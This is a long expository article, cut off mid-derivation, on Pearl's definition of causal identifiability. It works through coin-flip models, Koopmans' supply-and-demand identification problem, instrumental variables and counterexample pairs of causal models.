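# Pearl's definition of identifiability: when two models that agree on the observed distribution must agree on a quantity

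## Causal models, interventions and observed distributions

Causal inference is the study of how to learn about causes and effects, often from non-experimental data, such as records of patients whose doctors decided who took a drug. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the analyst's assumptions together leave it only one possible value. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a general definition of identifiability. Roughly, a quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of the measured variables also agree on that quantity. Pearl assumes that the analyst knows this distribution exactly, as if from an unlimited sample, so sampling error plays no part.

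### What a model contains

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable under study, together with a probability distribution over the background variables that feed into them. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each equation as

vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the other modelled variables in the equation (the "parents" of Vᵢ), and uᵢ for the background variables in it. The function fᵢ can have any shape.

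A structural equation uses an arrow instead of an equals sign because it runs one way only, with the right-hand side determining the left. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) illustrates this with an equation that the geneticist Sewall Wright would have written in the 1920s, y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra lets us rearrange this as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. Most work on identifiability also rules out feedback, which means the variables can be listed in an order where each equation uses only earlier ones.

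A hidden variable is an unmeasured variable in the model that may influence several of the measured ones. Bareinboim and colleagues put everything unmeasured among the background variables, while Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give hidden variables their own place in the model, each with its own source of noise. Both conventions give the same causal relations among the measured variables. As Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference*, some texts reserve the name "structural causal model" for the case in which all the background variables are independent of one another. Work on identifiability requires the wider sense, which allows them to be dependent, because the hard cases are those in which two measured variables share a hidden influence.

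Every such model produces an observed distribution, written P(v), which gives the joint probability of each combination of measured values when nobody intervenes. Solving the equations in order for one setting of the background variables gives one combination of measured values. The probability of that combination is the sum of the probabilities of all the background settings that lead to it.

As an example, let U be an unobserved fair coin flip with values 0 and 1. X takes the value of U. Y copies X with probability 0.5, copies U with probability 0.1, and takes the result of a new fair coin flip with probability 0.4.

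Suppose U comes up 1. Then X is 1 as well, and Y is 1 if it copies either of them (probability 0.6) or if the fresh coin lands on 1 (half of 0.4), which makes 0.8. The case U = 0 is the mirror image. Since each face of U has probability 0.5, the observed distribution is

- P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.4
- P(X=0, Y=0) = 0.4
- P(X=1, Y=0) = 0.1
- P(X=0, Y=1) = 0.1

Someone who measures only X and Y, without intervening, can never learn more than these four numbers. They determine the conditional probability P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

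### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph records which variables may enter which equations and leaves out everything else about the model. It has a point for each measured variable and an arrow from A to B if A may appear in the equation for B. A two-headed arc joins A and B if a hidden common cause may feed both equations, or if their background variables may be correlated. Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* describes the graph as a coarsening of the model that keeps the list of inputs to each function but not the function's form.

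The assumptions in such a diagram lie mainly in its missing links. An arrow means only that one variable may directly influence another, and the strength of that influence may be zero. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence. A missing two-headed arc likewise rules out any hidden common cause. Adding links to a graph therefore weakens the assumptions, and a graph with every possible link would encode almost none.

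Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) begins with a farming example that has both kinds of link. Farmers fumigate soil to control eelworms and raise the yield of oats. They insist on choosing the plots themselves, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. Last year's worms are a hidden common cause because they affect both which plots the farmers fumigate and, through this year's worms, how well the oats grow. Pearl draws no arrow from this year's worm count before treatment to the yield, because the investigator believes that these worms can harm the crop only through the populations that remain later in the season. The diagram records this belief, which comes from knowledge of eelworms.

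Data can only partly check such beliefs. Pearl (2009) counts seven causal assumptions in the chain Z → X → Y with no two-headed arcs, one for each of the four missing arrows and three missing arcs. Observing Z, X and Y cannot test any of these assumptions alone, but the seven together imply that Z and Y are independent among cases with the same value of X, which data can test. A dataset that violates this independence refutes the graph. Other graphs imply the same independence, so a dataset that satisfies it does not establish this one.

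In the coin model, the graph consists of an arrow X → Y and a two-headed arc between X and Y, because the unrecorded U enters both equations. The graph rules out only an influence of Y on X. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate an arc without an arrow with a game in which someone rolls two dice and an observer sees only their sum and difference. Neither number causes the other, and their association comes entirely from the hidden dice. For example, if the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0.

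### Intervention: replacing one equation

To intervene on X is to take away whatever normally determines X and set its value from outside. In the model, the intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X by the constant x and leaves all the other equations, and the distribution of the background variables, unchanged. Call the altered model Mₓ. The causal effect of X on Y is then the distribution that Y has in the altered model:

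P_M(y | do(x)) = P_Mₓ(y)

In his 1995 paper, Pearl wrote set(x) for the operation now written do(x) and credited the idea to the economists Strotz and Wold, who in 1960 described it as "wiping out" equations.

The intervention do(X=1) replaces the equation X = U in the coin model with X = 1. U is still a fair coin, and the rule for Y doesn't change. For each of Y's three rules, the table shows the probability that Y = 1 among the cases where X happened to be 1, and the probability that Y = 1 after the intervention.

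| Rule for Y | Probability of the rule | Chance that Y=1, given that X=1 was observed | Chance that Y=1, after do(X=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy U | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fresh coin | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

So P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 while P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.75, and the whole difference comes from the middle row. If we observe X = 1, the hidden coin U must have come up 1, so copying U also gives 1. If we instead set X to 1, U is still 0 half the time, so the middle row contributes only 0.05 instead of 0.1.

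The difference can be much larger than 0.05. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension appears only in resistant patients, and physicians tend to prescribe a drug when they see it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if a health official gave the drug to everybody, and 40% would survive if the official withheld it from everybody. Patients on the drug do well in the records because the physicians' rule makes resistant people more likely to receive it. Taking the observed difference for the effect would therefore give the wrong sign.

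Changing one equation and keeping the rest assumes that the other mechanisms would stay the same. Wang and colleagues call this the autonomy assumption and explain that it can fail in practice because a treatment may change how patients behave or how the outcome is measured, which changes the equation for Y. In that case P(y|do(x)) is still well defined in the model, but it no longer describes what would happen if someone carried out the treatment. Identifiability concerns the quantity in the model, so proving it does not correct a model that doesn't fit the world.

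### Graphs without hidden common causes

In one class of models the step from watching to intervening is easy. If the graph has no cycles and no two-headed arcs, so that the background variables of different equations are independent, the observed distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

An intervention on X removes the equation for X, and what corresponds to it in the product is the factor P(x | pa_X). The distribution of the other variables after do(x) is therefore the same product with that factor struck out and with X set to x wherever it appears in the remaining factors:

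P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over all variables except X, with X = x

This is the truncated factorization, also called the "manipulation theorem". Wang and colleagues trace it to James Robins, who published it in 1986 as the g-formula. Others later rediscovered it independently.

In the chain Z → X → Y the observed distribution is P(z)P(x|z)P(y|x). Strike out P(x|z), and P(z)P(y|x) remains. Summing over z gives P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x), so here watching and intervening agree. Pearl (2009) also works through a graph with three measured covariates, in which Z₁ and Z₂ influence Z₃, Z₁ and Z₃ influence the treatment, and Z₂ and Z₃ influence the outcome along with the treatment. The same deletion gives

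P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z₁) P(z₂) P(z₃ | z₁, z₂) P(y | z₂, z₃, x), summed over z₁, z₂ and z₃

Statisticians would call this adjusting for the three covariates. The formula follows from the graph, without any need to decide which covariates count as confounders. The shapes of the functions do not matter either, since every factor on the right is an ordinary conditional probability that can be estimated from data on the measured variables.

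If the analyst applies the same recipe to the coin model but overlooks the hidden coin U, the product is P(x)P(y | x). Truncation leaves P(y | x), which gives 0.8 instead of 0.75. The correct product includes U, and its factor for Y is P(y | x, u), which the analyst cannot compute from data on X and Y alone.

Suppose now that the analyst records U, and that X copies U only nine times in ten and otherwise takes the opposite value. The truncated product is P(u)P(y|x,u). Among cases with X = 1, the chance that Y = 1 is 0.8 when U = 1 and 0.7 when U = 0. Since U is a fair coin, the average is 0.75, the same causal effect as before. The conditional probability P(Y=1|X=1) falls from 0.8 to 0.79 because, unlike the causal effect, it depends on how X is determined.

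Recording U would not have been enough in the original version. There X always equals U, so no case combines X = 1 with U = 0, and the 0.7 cannot be estimated from the data. Kivva and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only models in which every combination of measured values has a probability above zero. Under that condition, an analyst who knows the graph can compute every causal effect from P if every variable is measured and no two variables share a hidden cause. But Bareinboim and colleagues call the assumption that all relevant factors are measured too stringent for most real-world cases.

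### What the analyst actually has

All the numbers for the coin model came from its equations, which an analyst normally doesn't have. Bareinboim and colleagues mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics as exceptions, where researchers can sometimes work out the mechanisms and calculate any effect directly. Elsewhere the analyst has the observed distribution and, with luck, enough knowledge of the subject to draw a graph.

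A model determines exactly one observed distribution P, but P does not determine a single model, as *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) notes. Many sets of equations lead to the same P, and many of these may fit the same graph too. For instance, other rules for Y could also produce the four probabilities of the coin model. Some quantities, such as P(Y=1|X=1), have the same value under every model that leads to P, because they can be computed from P itself. But a causal effect depends on the equations, which the analyst has not seen, so two of these models might give different values for it. The question is therefore which quantities can have only one value given P, and perhaps a graph, but not the equations.

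## From identified parameters to Pearl's general definition, 1950 to 2009

Economists worked on this question long before Pearl because they wanted to use records of prices and quantities to infer how buyers, sellers and investors behave. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the question a general form. Both wrote for the Cowles Commission, an American economic research institute, and took much of their vocabulary from Leonid Hurwicz's "Generalization of the Concept of Identification", which the Commission published the same year.

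Koopmans and Reiersøl use "structure" for one fully specified set of equations together with one distribution for the unobserved variables, which Pearl would call a model. Their "model" is a set of such structures, which Pearl would call a model class. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of the observed variables. A parameter is identifiable in a given structure if it has the same value in every equivalent structure in the set. Koopmans and Reiersøl extend this definition to characteristics other than parameters, such as the form of a relationship, and they use Hurwicz's terms to include equations with no fixed parametric form.

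Like Pearl, they set sampling error aside and ask what the exact distribution of the observed variables leaves open.

### A slope that data cannot fix

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, had already explained the difficulty with the market for a single good. Let p be its price and q the quantity sold, each measured from its average. Then

demand: q = −αp + u

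supply: q = γp + v

where α and γ are positive, and u and v are unobserved shifts in what buyers want and what sellers offer. Both shifts average zero, and they may be correlated. These are ordinary equations, not one-way assignments, because price and quantity settle together at the point where the two lines cross.

Suppose α and γ both equal 1. The lines then cross at p = (u − v)/2 and q = (u + v)/2. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows these true equations. He adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and announces the result as demand. Then he mixes the two in the proportions two fifths and three fifths and announces that as supply:

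q = −(1/3)p + (2u + v)/3

q = (1/5)p + (2u + 3v)/5

The forged lines cross at the same p and q as the true ones for every value of u and v. As required, demand slopes down, supply slopes up, and the new shifts average zero. So no number of observations can distinguish the two models. Yet if the price went up by one unit and nothing else changed, buyers would cut their purchases by one unit in the true model and by a third of a unit in the forged one.

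Regressing quantity on price doesn't help either. If u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variances, price and quantity are uncorrelated too. The fitted line then has a slope of zero, which is neither the demand slope nor the supply slope.

### An excluded variable that fixes it

Koopmans then supposes that the good is a crop and that rainfall r affects the supply:

supply: q = γp + δr + v

Rainfall enters the supply equation but not the demand equation, and it is independent of u and v. Mixing any of the supply equation into demand therefore brings in rainfall, which the demand equation may not contain. Moving the rainfall term into the unobserved shift would make that shift correlated with rainfall, which the assumptions also forbid. Only the true demand equation satisfies the assumptions, so it is identified. The supply equation is not, because mixing in some of the demand equation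 adds no forbidden variable.

The demand slope also has a formula. Take the covariance of each side of the demand equation with r:

cov(r, q) = −α cov(r, p) + cov(r, u)

The last term is zero because rainfall is independent of u, so

−α = cov(r, q) / cov(r, p)

With α = γ = δ = 1 and a rainfall variance of 1, the covariances are 1/2 and −1/2, so their ratio is −1, the true slope.

Rainfall here is an instrumental variable. Brito states the general conditions for linear models in *Instrumental Sets*. To find the coefficient c of X in the equation for Y, we need a variable Z that is correlated with X and independent of every unobserved influence on Y that does not act through X. Then c = σ_ZY/σ_ZX, where σ stands for a covariance. This formula holds even if X and Y have a hidden common cause. In a causal graph, the simplest case is Z → X → Y with a two-headed arc between X and Y.

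The formula fails if δ = 0, because rain then has no effect on the crop and both covariances are zero. The prankster's first forgery works again. Koopmans points out that his assumptions allow rain to affect supply but do not require it, so whether the data fix the demand slope depends on the true value of δ. He gives matching conditions for a system of G linear equations. To identify an equation by exclusions alone, the analyst must exclude at least G − 1 variables from it. These variables must also appear in the other equations, in a pattern that makes a certain determinant of their coefficients non-zero.

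Data can sometimes determine part of an equation. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply depends on neither. The data again cannot determine the price slope of demand. But every mixture of the two equations multiplies both income coefficients by the same factor, so their ratio is the same in all equivalent structures. An analyst could therefore learn how much last year's income affects demand relative to this year's without learning how buyers respond to price.

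### Identifiable in one structure, or in all of them

Koopmans and Reiersøl give another case in which identifiability depends on the true model. Two quantities lie exactly on a line with slope β, and we measure both with normally distributed errors that may be correlated. If the first quantity is itself normal, the measurements are jointly normal, so the data can reveal only their means, variances and covariance. Any β will fit these if we make the first quantity vary little enough and let the errors account for the rest.

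Now suppose that the first quantity has a skewed distribution. Normal errors add nothing to third moments, so if x and y are the two measurements, less their means,

β = E[x²y] / E[x³]

and the slope has only one possible value. The equations are the same in both cases, and only the shape of a distribution has changed.

For this reason Koopmans and Reiersøl define identifiability relative to a particular structure, and call a characteristic "uniformly identifiable" only if it is identifiable in every structure of the set. They also prove that whether a characteristic is identifiable depends only on the observed distribution, so an analyst can in principle test for identifiability. In the crop market, δ = 0 exactly when rainfall and price are uncorrelated, which the analyst can check in the data.

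Pearl's definition corresponds to the uniform version, since it requires agreement between any two models in the class that have the same observed distribution. Under this definition, the demand slope is identifiable in the class that requires δ ≠ 0 but not in the class that allows δ = 0. Brito uses an intermediate requirement, identification "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions that have zero volume in the space of parameter values, such as δ = 0.

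### When there is no parameter to solve for

In a linear model, identification comes down to solving equations. Pearl (2009) uses the disease and symptom, x and y = βx + u, both scaled to have variance 1. If other causes of the symptom may be correlated with the disease, the data give

cov(X, Y) = β + cov(X, U)

which is one equation with two unknowns. A covariance of 0.5 could mean that β = 0.5 and the other causes are uncorrelated with the disease, or that β = 0 and they account for everything. If we may assume that cov(X, U) = 0, then β has the unique solution 0.5.

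Without the assumption of linearity, the model becomes y = f(x, u) with f unknown, and there is no β to solve for. We cannot solve for f instead, because f is never unique. For example, suppose u is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y = 1 when u < 0.75 if X = 1 and when u < 0.25 if X = 0. Replacing u with 1 − u in this rule gives a different function but the same observed distribution, and the same distribution of Y after any intervention on X.

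The causal effect may well be unique, but it isn't a symbol in the equations. To get P(y|do(x)), we replace the equation for X and work out what happens to Y. Pearl objects that the older phrase "has a unique solution" doesn't directly apply to a quantity defined by such a procedure.

The usual textbook definition has a similar gap outside causal inference. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe it for parametric models, where θ is identifiable if different values of θ always produce different distributions. They ask whether parameters are the only things one can identify, and whether the idea needs a parametric model. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give the econometric definition for a whole model, which is identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. The relabelled pair above fails that requirement even when the causal effect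 is determined. Koopmans and Reiersøl avoided this problem by comparing the values of one chosen characteristic, and Pearl does the same for quantities that interventions define.

### Pearl's wordings, 1995 to 2009

In his 1995 article on causal diagrams, Pearl called the causal effect of X on Y identifiable, given a graph G, if it can be "computed uniquely from any positive distribution" that the measured variables could have under G. A positive distribution gives every combination of values a probability above zero. "Computed uniquely" could mean that there is a formula, or only that there is a single right answer. Pearl made his meaning clearer just after the definition, where he wrote that to prove an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to present two sets of equations that fit the graph and induce the same observed distribution but different causal effects.

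Galles and Pearl (1995), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, made this comparison part of the definition. They kept the phrase about computing the effect uniquely and explained that it means the causal effects must be equal in every pair of models that produce the same positive distribution. They contrasted their problem with the traditional one of estimating coefficients, since they assumed nothing about the form of the equations or the distribution of the errors.

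Galles and Pearl's definition does not mention the graph. Taken literally, it lets us compare two models with quite different graphs, which makes the test far stricter. They surely meant the two models to share a graph, because their main theorem is about identifiability "in a graph G". Later in the paper they also use the word more narrowly, calling an effect identifiable if Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, can turn it into an expression without interventions. They noted that this was sufficient for identifiability as they had defined it, but that nobody had yet shown it to be necessary.

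Pearl's book *Causality* (2000) gives the general definition on page 77, for any computable quantity Q(M) of a model M. Q is identifiable in a class of models if any two models from the class that produce the same observed distribution P(v) also give Q the same value. If the analyst can estimate only certain features of P(v), then Q is identifiable from those features if any two models in the class that share them agree on Q. Pearl then specialises the definition to causal effects, where the effect of X on Y is identifiable from a graph G if any two models that have this graph and the same positive P(v) agree on P(y|do(x)).

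In the 2009 survey, Pearl replaced the class by a set of assumptions A. Q is identifiable given A if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A,

P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

| Wording | Quantity | Models compared | What the two models share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl, 1995 | Causal effect | Any two that fit the graph G | Positive observed distribution |
| Galles and Pearl, 1995 | Causal effect | Any two; no graph mentioned | Positive observed distribution |
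| *Causality*, 2000, general | Any computable Q(M) | Any two in a chosen class | Observed distribution, or stated features of it |
| *Causality*, 2000, causal effects | Causal effect | Any two with the graph G | Positive observed distribution |
| Pearl, 2009 | Any Q(M) | Any two that satisfy A | Observed distribution |

A class of models and a set of assumptions are equivalent, because any set of assumptions defines the class of models that satisfy it, and any class corresponds to the assumption that the true model belongs to it. A can include the graph, linearity or positivity as assumptions. The 2009 version doesn't mention positivity, so an analyst who wants that restriction has to add it to A.

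### What the definition needs as input

"Computable" here means that we could, in principle, work out Q from a fully specified model, which includes all the equations and the distribution of the background variables. Causal effects are computable, and so is anything we calculate from them, such as the average difference E(Y|do(x′)) − E(Y|do(x″)) that Pearl uses to compare two levels of a treatment. An ordinary conditional probability like P(y|x) is also computable, and it is identifiable in every class of models because P(v) alone determines it. The recovery rate among the next hundred patients is not computable, because the model determines only its distribution and the actual figure depends on chance.

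Q(M) can also be a counterfactual probability. Pearl writes Yₓ(u) for the value that Y would take in individual u if X were x. Since a model contains the equation for Y, we can evaluate it for the same u with X = 1 and again with X = 0, and see whether the treatment makes a difference to that individual. The probability that Y would be 1 with treatment and 0 without it is therefore a valid Q(M).

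This quantity can vary even when the causal effects do not. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a treatment X, so that X and the outcome Y share no hidden cause, and two models describe how patients respond.

| Type of patient | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only if treated | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0 | 0.25 |
| Recovers either way | 0.25 | 0 |
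| Never recovers | 0.25 | 0 |

In both models, 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients recover, so the observed distributions are the same, and so are the causal effects. But the share of patients who recover only because of the treatment is 50% in model A and 75% in model B. In the class of models with the graph X → Y, the causal effect is therefore identifiable, but this share is not.

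The same quantity can be identifiable in one class of models and not in another, so calling an effect identifiable makes sense only with reference to a class, although authors often leave the class to the context. In Koopmans's summary, a thing is identifiable if knowledge of the observed distribution implies knowledge of it, given a model that we accept as valid. If the real process lies outside the class, the data can lead to a unique but wrong answer.

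*Causality*'s clause about partial features makes explicit that what the analyst observes is a separate choice. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives this choice its own symbol and uses a map that takes each possible state of the world, under a given way of collecting data, to the resulting distribution of the data. A target is identified if any two states that the map sends to the same distribution have the same target value. Changing how the data are collected changes the map, and can change whether the target is identified.

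The definition refers to any two models because nobody knows which model is true. We can check whether the candidate models agree with each other, but not whether they agree with the truth. So a single counterexample pair refutes identifiability, however strange its equations, provided both models belong to the class. Anyone who finds the pair absurd has to say which assumption it violates and add that assumption to the definition of the class.

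If two models produce the same distribution of data but give Q different values, θ₁ and θ₂, no estimator can converge to the right value under both, however much computing power it uses. *Statistics in the Age of AI* includes a short proof. Suppose an estimator did converge to the right value under both. With enough data, its estimate would be close to θ₁ with probability near 1 and, because the data have the same distribution under both models, also close to θ₂ with probability near 1. But one estimate can't be close to two separate values at once, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

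*Computational Identifiability* (2026) proposes a notion of identifiability that, unlike Pearl's, depends on computation. It starts from a probability distribution over causal models and a set of candidate estimators, and treats identifiability as a finite search. This may be useful where nobody has worked out the theory. But a search that samples models could miss a rare pair that agree on the observed distribution and disagree on the quantity, and under Pearl's definition one such pair is enough to make the quantity non-identifiable.

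### Pairwise agreement means that Q is a function of P

The 2009 survey draws a conclusion from the definition: if Q is identifiable, it depends on P only. More exactly, Q is identifiable in a class if and only if there is a function g such that

Q(M) = g(P(M)) for every model M in the class.

One direction is immediate. If such a g exists and two models in the class have P(M₁) = P(M₂), then applying g to this shared distribution gives both Q(M₁) and Q(M₂), so they are equal.

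For the other direction, suppose that any two models in the class with the same observed distribution agree on Q. Then for each distribution p that at least one model in the class produces, all the models in the class that produce p give Q the same value, even if there are infinitely many of them. Let g(p) be that value. For every model M in the class, g(P(M)) = Q(M), because M is one of the models that produce P(M).

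The argument fails without pairwise agreement because g would need two values at the same p, and a function can have only one. In the crop market without rainfall, for example, the same distribution of prices and quantities is consistent with demand slopes of both −1 and −1/3.

Some of these functions appeared earlier. With the graph X → Y and no hidden common cause, g maps P to the conditional probability P(y|x). For the demand slope in the rainfall example, g maps P to the ratio of two covariances. The proof shows that the right value exists for each p, but it does not give a formula for g or show that anyone can write one down or estimate g.

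The proof also does not define g for distributions that no model in the class can produce. For example, data can violate the independence that the chain Z → X → Y implies. An analyst could still calculate P(y|x) from such data, but the result would not be the causal effect in any model of the class.

Some authors define identifiability directly in terms of a function of the distribution. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) calls a quantity f(w) of a parameter w identifiable if f(w) = T(P_w) for some measurable function T of the distribution. Measurability is a technical condition that allows probabilities to be assigned to statements about the function's value. Pairwise agreement does not guarantee measurability, so the 2026 definition is slightly stricter than Pearl's on this point.

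### Smaller classes and fewer observations

Suppose Q is identifiable in a class of models, and we add an assumption that removes some of them. Any two models that remain were in the original class, so if they produce the same distribution, they still agree on Q. Adding an assumption therefore preserves identifiability, and the same g still works. An added assumption can also make an unidentifiable Q identifiable, if it removes at least one model from every pair that produces the same distribution but disagrees on Q.

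For example, suppose we assume that the treatment never prevents a recovery. This rules out model B, because a quarter of its patients recover only if untreated. In every remaining model, the share who recover only because of the treatment equals the difference between the two recovery rates, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the share is now identifiable.

An extra assumption may rule out some counterexample pairs and leave others. In the crop market without rainfall, with u and v equally variable, suppose we also assume that the two shifts are independent and normal. This rules out the earlier alternative model, because its shifts, (2u + v)/3 and (2u + 3v)/5, are correlated. But a model with a demand slope of −2 and a supply slope of 1/2 has shifts (3u − v)/2 and (u + 3v)/4, whose covariance is zero. It satisfies the new assumption and still agrees with the original model on the observed distribution.

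Koopmans shows that once rainfall is in the supply equation, assuming that u and v are independent also identifies the supply slope, which rainfall alone could not do. Since the demand slope is known, we can compute u = q + αp for each observation. By assumption, u is independent of v, and it does not enter the supply equation, so it can serve as an instrument for supply, which gives γ = cov(u, q)/cov(u, p).

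More recent work looks for such assumptions systematically. *Computational Identifiability* lists linearity, non-normal distributions and monotonicity among the assumptions that may make an otherwise unidentifiable quantity identifiable, and notes that working out their consequences by hand is hard, especially for nonlinear models. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) explicitly includes the constraints in the definition of identifiability and tests for it with arithmetic circuits, which represent a calculation as a network of sums and products. It gives examples of causal effects that become identifiable under various kinds of constraint.

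If the assumptions narrow the class to a single model, every quantity is identifiable, because there is no second model to disagree with. Koopmans and Reiersøl warned against specifying a model out of a "desire for identifiability". They wrote that the assumptions should be based on prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly on simplicity.

Koopmans and Reiersøl distinguish assumptions that reduce the set of distributions a class of models can produce from those that only remove models whose distributions the remaining models can also produce. Data can contradict only the first kind. They note that when the restrictions on a linear equation are just sufficient to identify it, none of them is testable. Leaving rainfall out of the demand equation is a restriction of this kind.

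Suppose, however, that a second variable s, perhaps the number of frosty nights, also affects supply and does not enter demand. Then cov(r, q)/cov(r, p) and cov(s, q)/cov(s, p) must both equal the demand slope. If the two ratios differ, at least one of the assumptions is false. But the ratios could also agree if both exclusions are wrong and bias them equally.

Observing less can make an identifiable quantity unidentifiable, but not the reverse. Suppose the analyst sees only some features of P(v). Two models that produce the same P(v) also share these features, but models that share the features may differ in P(v). Identifiability therefore requires at least as many pairs of models to agree on the quantity, and possibly more.

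For example, suppose a fair coin again decides who gets a treatment. One office records whether each patient was treated and another records whether each recovered, but neither records names, so the two lists can't be matched. Half the patients were treated and half recovered. Perhaps every treated patient recovered and no one else did, in which case P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 1. Or perhaps the treatment did nothing and half of each group recovered, in which case it is 0.5. The two separate distributions therefore don't identify P(Y=1|do(X=1)), though the joint distribution would.

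How much of the observed distribution an analyst needs depends on the quantity being identified. The demand slope in the crop market depends on only two covariances, so the analyst can discard the rest of the joint distribution of rainfall, price and quantity. For the line with measurement errors in both variables, the full distribution determines the slope if the true quantity is skewed, as we saw. But the skewness appears only in the third and higher moments, so an analyst who keeps just the means, variances and covariance cannot determine the slope, as in the normal case.

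## How the definition proves or refutes identifiability of a causal effect

Two models with the same graph and observed distribution but different values of a causal effect are enough to show that the graph does not make the effect identifiable. Proving that an effect is identifiable is harder, because it requires ruling out such a pair among infinitely many models, which cannot be checked one by one. A proof therefore starts from something true of every model with the graph and derives one formula that gives the effect from the observed distribution in all of them.

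### Refuting with one pair

The coin model's graph has an arrow X → Y and a two-headed arc between X and Y, a structure Pearl (1995) calls a bow-pattern. Let X equal the hidden coin U as before, but let Y copy X with probability a, copy U with probability b, and otherwise take the result of a fresh fair coin, where a + b = 0.6.

When X = 1, U is also 1, so it makes no difference which of them Y copies:

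P(Y=1 | X=1) = a + b + 0.2 = 0.8

This holds for every choice of a. The case X = 0 is the mirror image, so all these models produce the same observed distribution. After do(X=1), however, U is 1 only half the time, and

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = a + b/2 + 0.2 = 0.5 + a/2

| a | b | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 after do(X=1)) | P(Y=1 after do(X=0)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

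Setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance that Y = 1 by 0.5 in one model and by 0.1 in the other, and no amount of data on X and Y can distinguish the two models. The effect is therefore not identifiable from this graph. In both models X affects Y, and U affects both X and Y, so the pair can't be dismissed for leaving out part of the graph.

Extreme values of a give a more familiar version of the same argument. Valtorta and Huang (2007), in *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks*, describe the 1950s debate over smoking and lung cancer, when the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the craving for nicotine and the disease. The association between X and Y comes entirely from the effect of X when a = 0.6, and entirely from the hidden cause when a = 0, in which case smoking would not cause lung cancer. Both models fit the graph, because an arrow from X to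 Y means only that X may affect Y.

In the coin model, X always equals U, which may seem an unusual kind of hidden cause. Valtorta and Huang give a pair of models in which U, again a fair coin, only makes some values of X more likely.

| | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=0) when U=0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| P(X=0) when U=1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| P(Y=0) when X and U are equal | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| P(Y=0) when X and U differ | 0.2 | 0.15 |
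| Probability of each combination of X and Y | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P(Y=0) after do(X=0) | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The effect isn't unique here even though every combination of U, X and Y has a positive probability. But a pair of models refutes identifiability only for a quantity on which the two models disagree. The chance that Y = 0 after do(X=1) is also 0.45 in M₁ and also 0.40 in M₂. The average difference between the two treatments is therefore zero in both models, so this pair alone doesn't show whether that difference is identifiable. The coin pair shows that it isn't, because the difference is 0.5 in one model and 0.1 in the other.

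The same method works for effects within a subgroup, meaning effects conditional on a further variable Z. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) states it as a lemma, again using two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution.

A pair of models for a small graph can also refute identifiability in a larger one. Suppose a hidden common cause joins X to one of its children, C, and a directed path leads from C to Y. Let C play the role that Y plays in the coin pair. Let each later variable on one directed path from C to Y copy the variable before it with probability 0.8 and otherwise take the value of a fresh coin flip, and let all the other measured variables be independent coin flips. The two models still agree on the observed distribution, which gives every combination of values a positive probability, but they disagree about the effect of X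 on Y. This proves Pearl's claim that the effect of X on Y in such a graph is never identifiable, whatever else the analyst measures.

Adding links to a graph cannot make an unidentifiable effect identifiable, because any pair of models that fits the original graph also fits the one with more links.

### Proving with a formula: the back-door adjustment

The simplest proof is for the graph X → Y with no hidden common cause. Pearl's 2009 survey gives the equation for Y as y = f(x, u), with f unknown. After do(x), the mean of Y is the mean of f(x, u) over the whole distribution of u. Among cases where X was observed to be x, the mean of Y is the mean of f(x, u) over the values of u in those cases. Since u is independent of X, these two means are equal in every model with this graph. The second mean depends only on the observed distribution, so any two models that agree on that distribution must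 agree on the mean of Y after do(x), even if their functions f differ.

A hidden common cause makes the argument longer. Galles and Pearl use an example about a wet pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone turns on the sprinkler, and rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet. We have records of rain R, sprinkler X and wetness Y, but not of the season S. In every model with this graph,

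P(s, r, x, y) = P(s) P(r|s) P(x|s) P(y|x, r)

To get the distribution after do(x), we strike out the factor for X:

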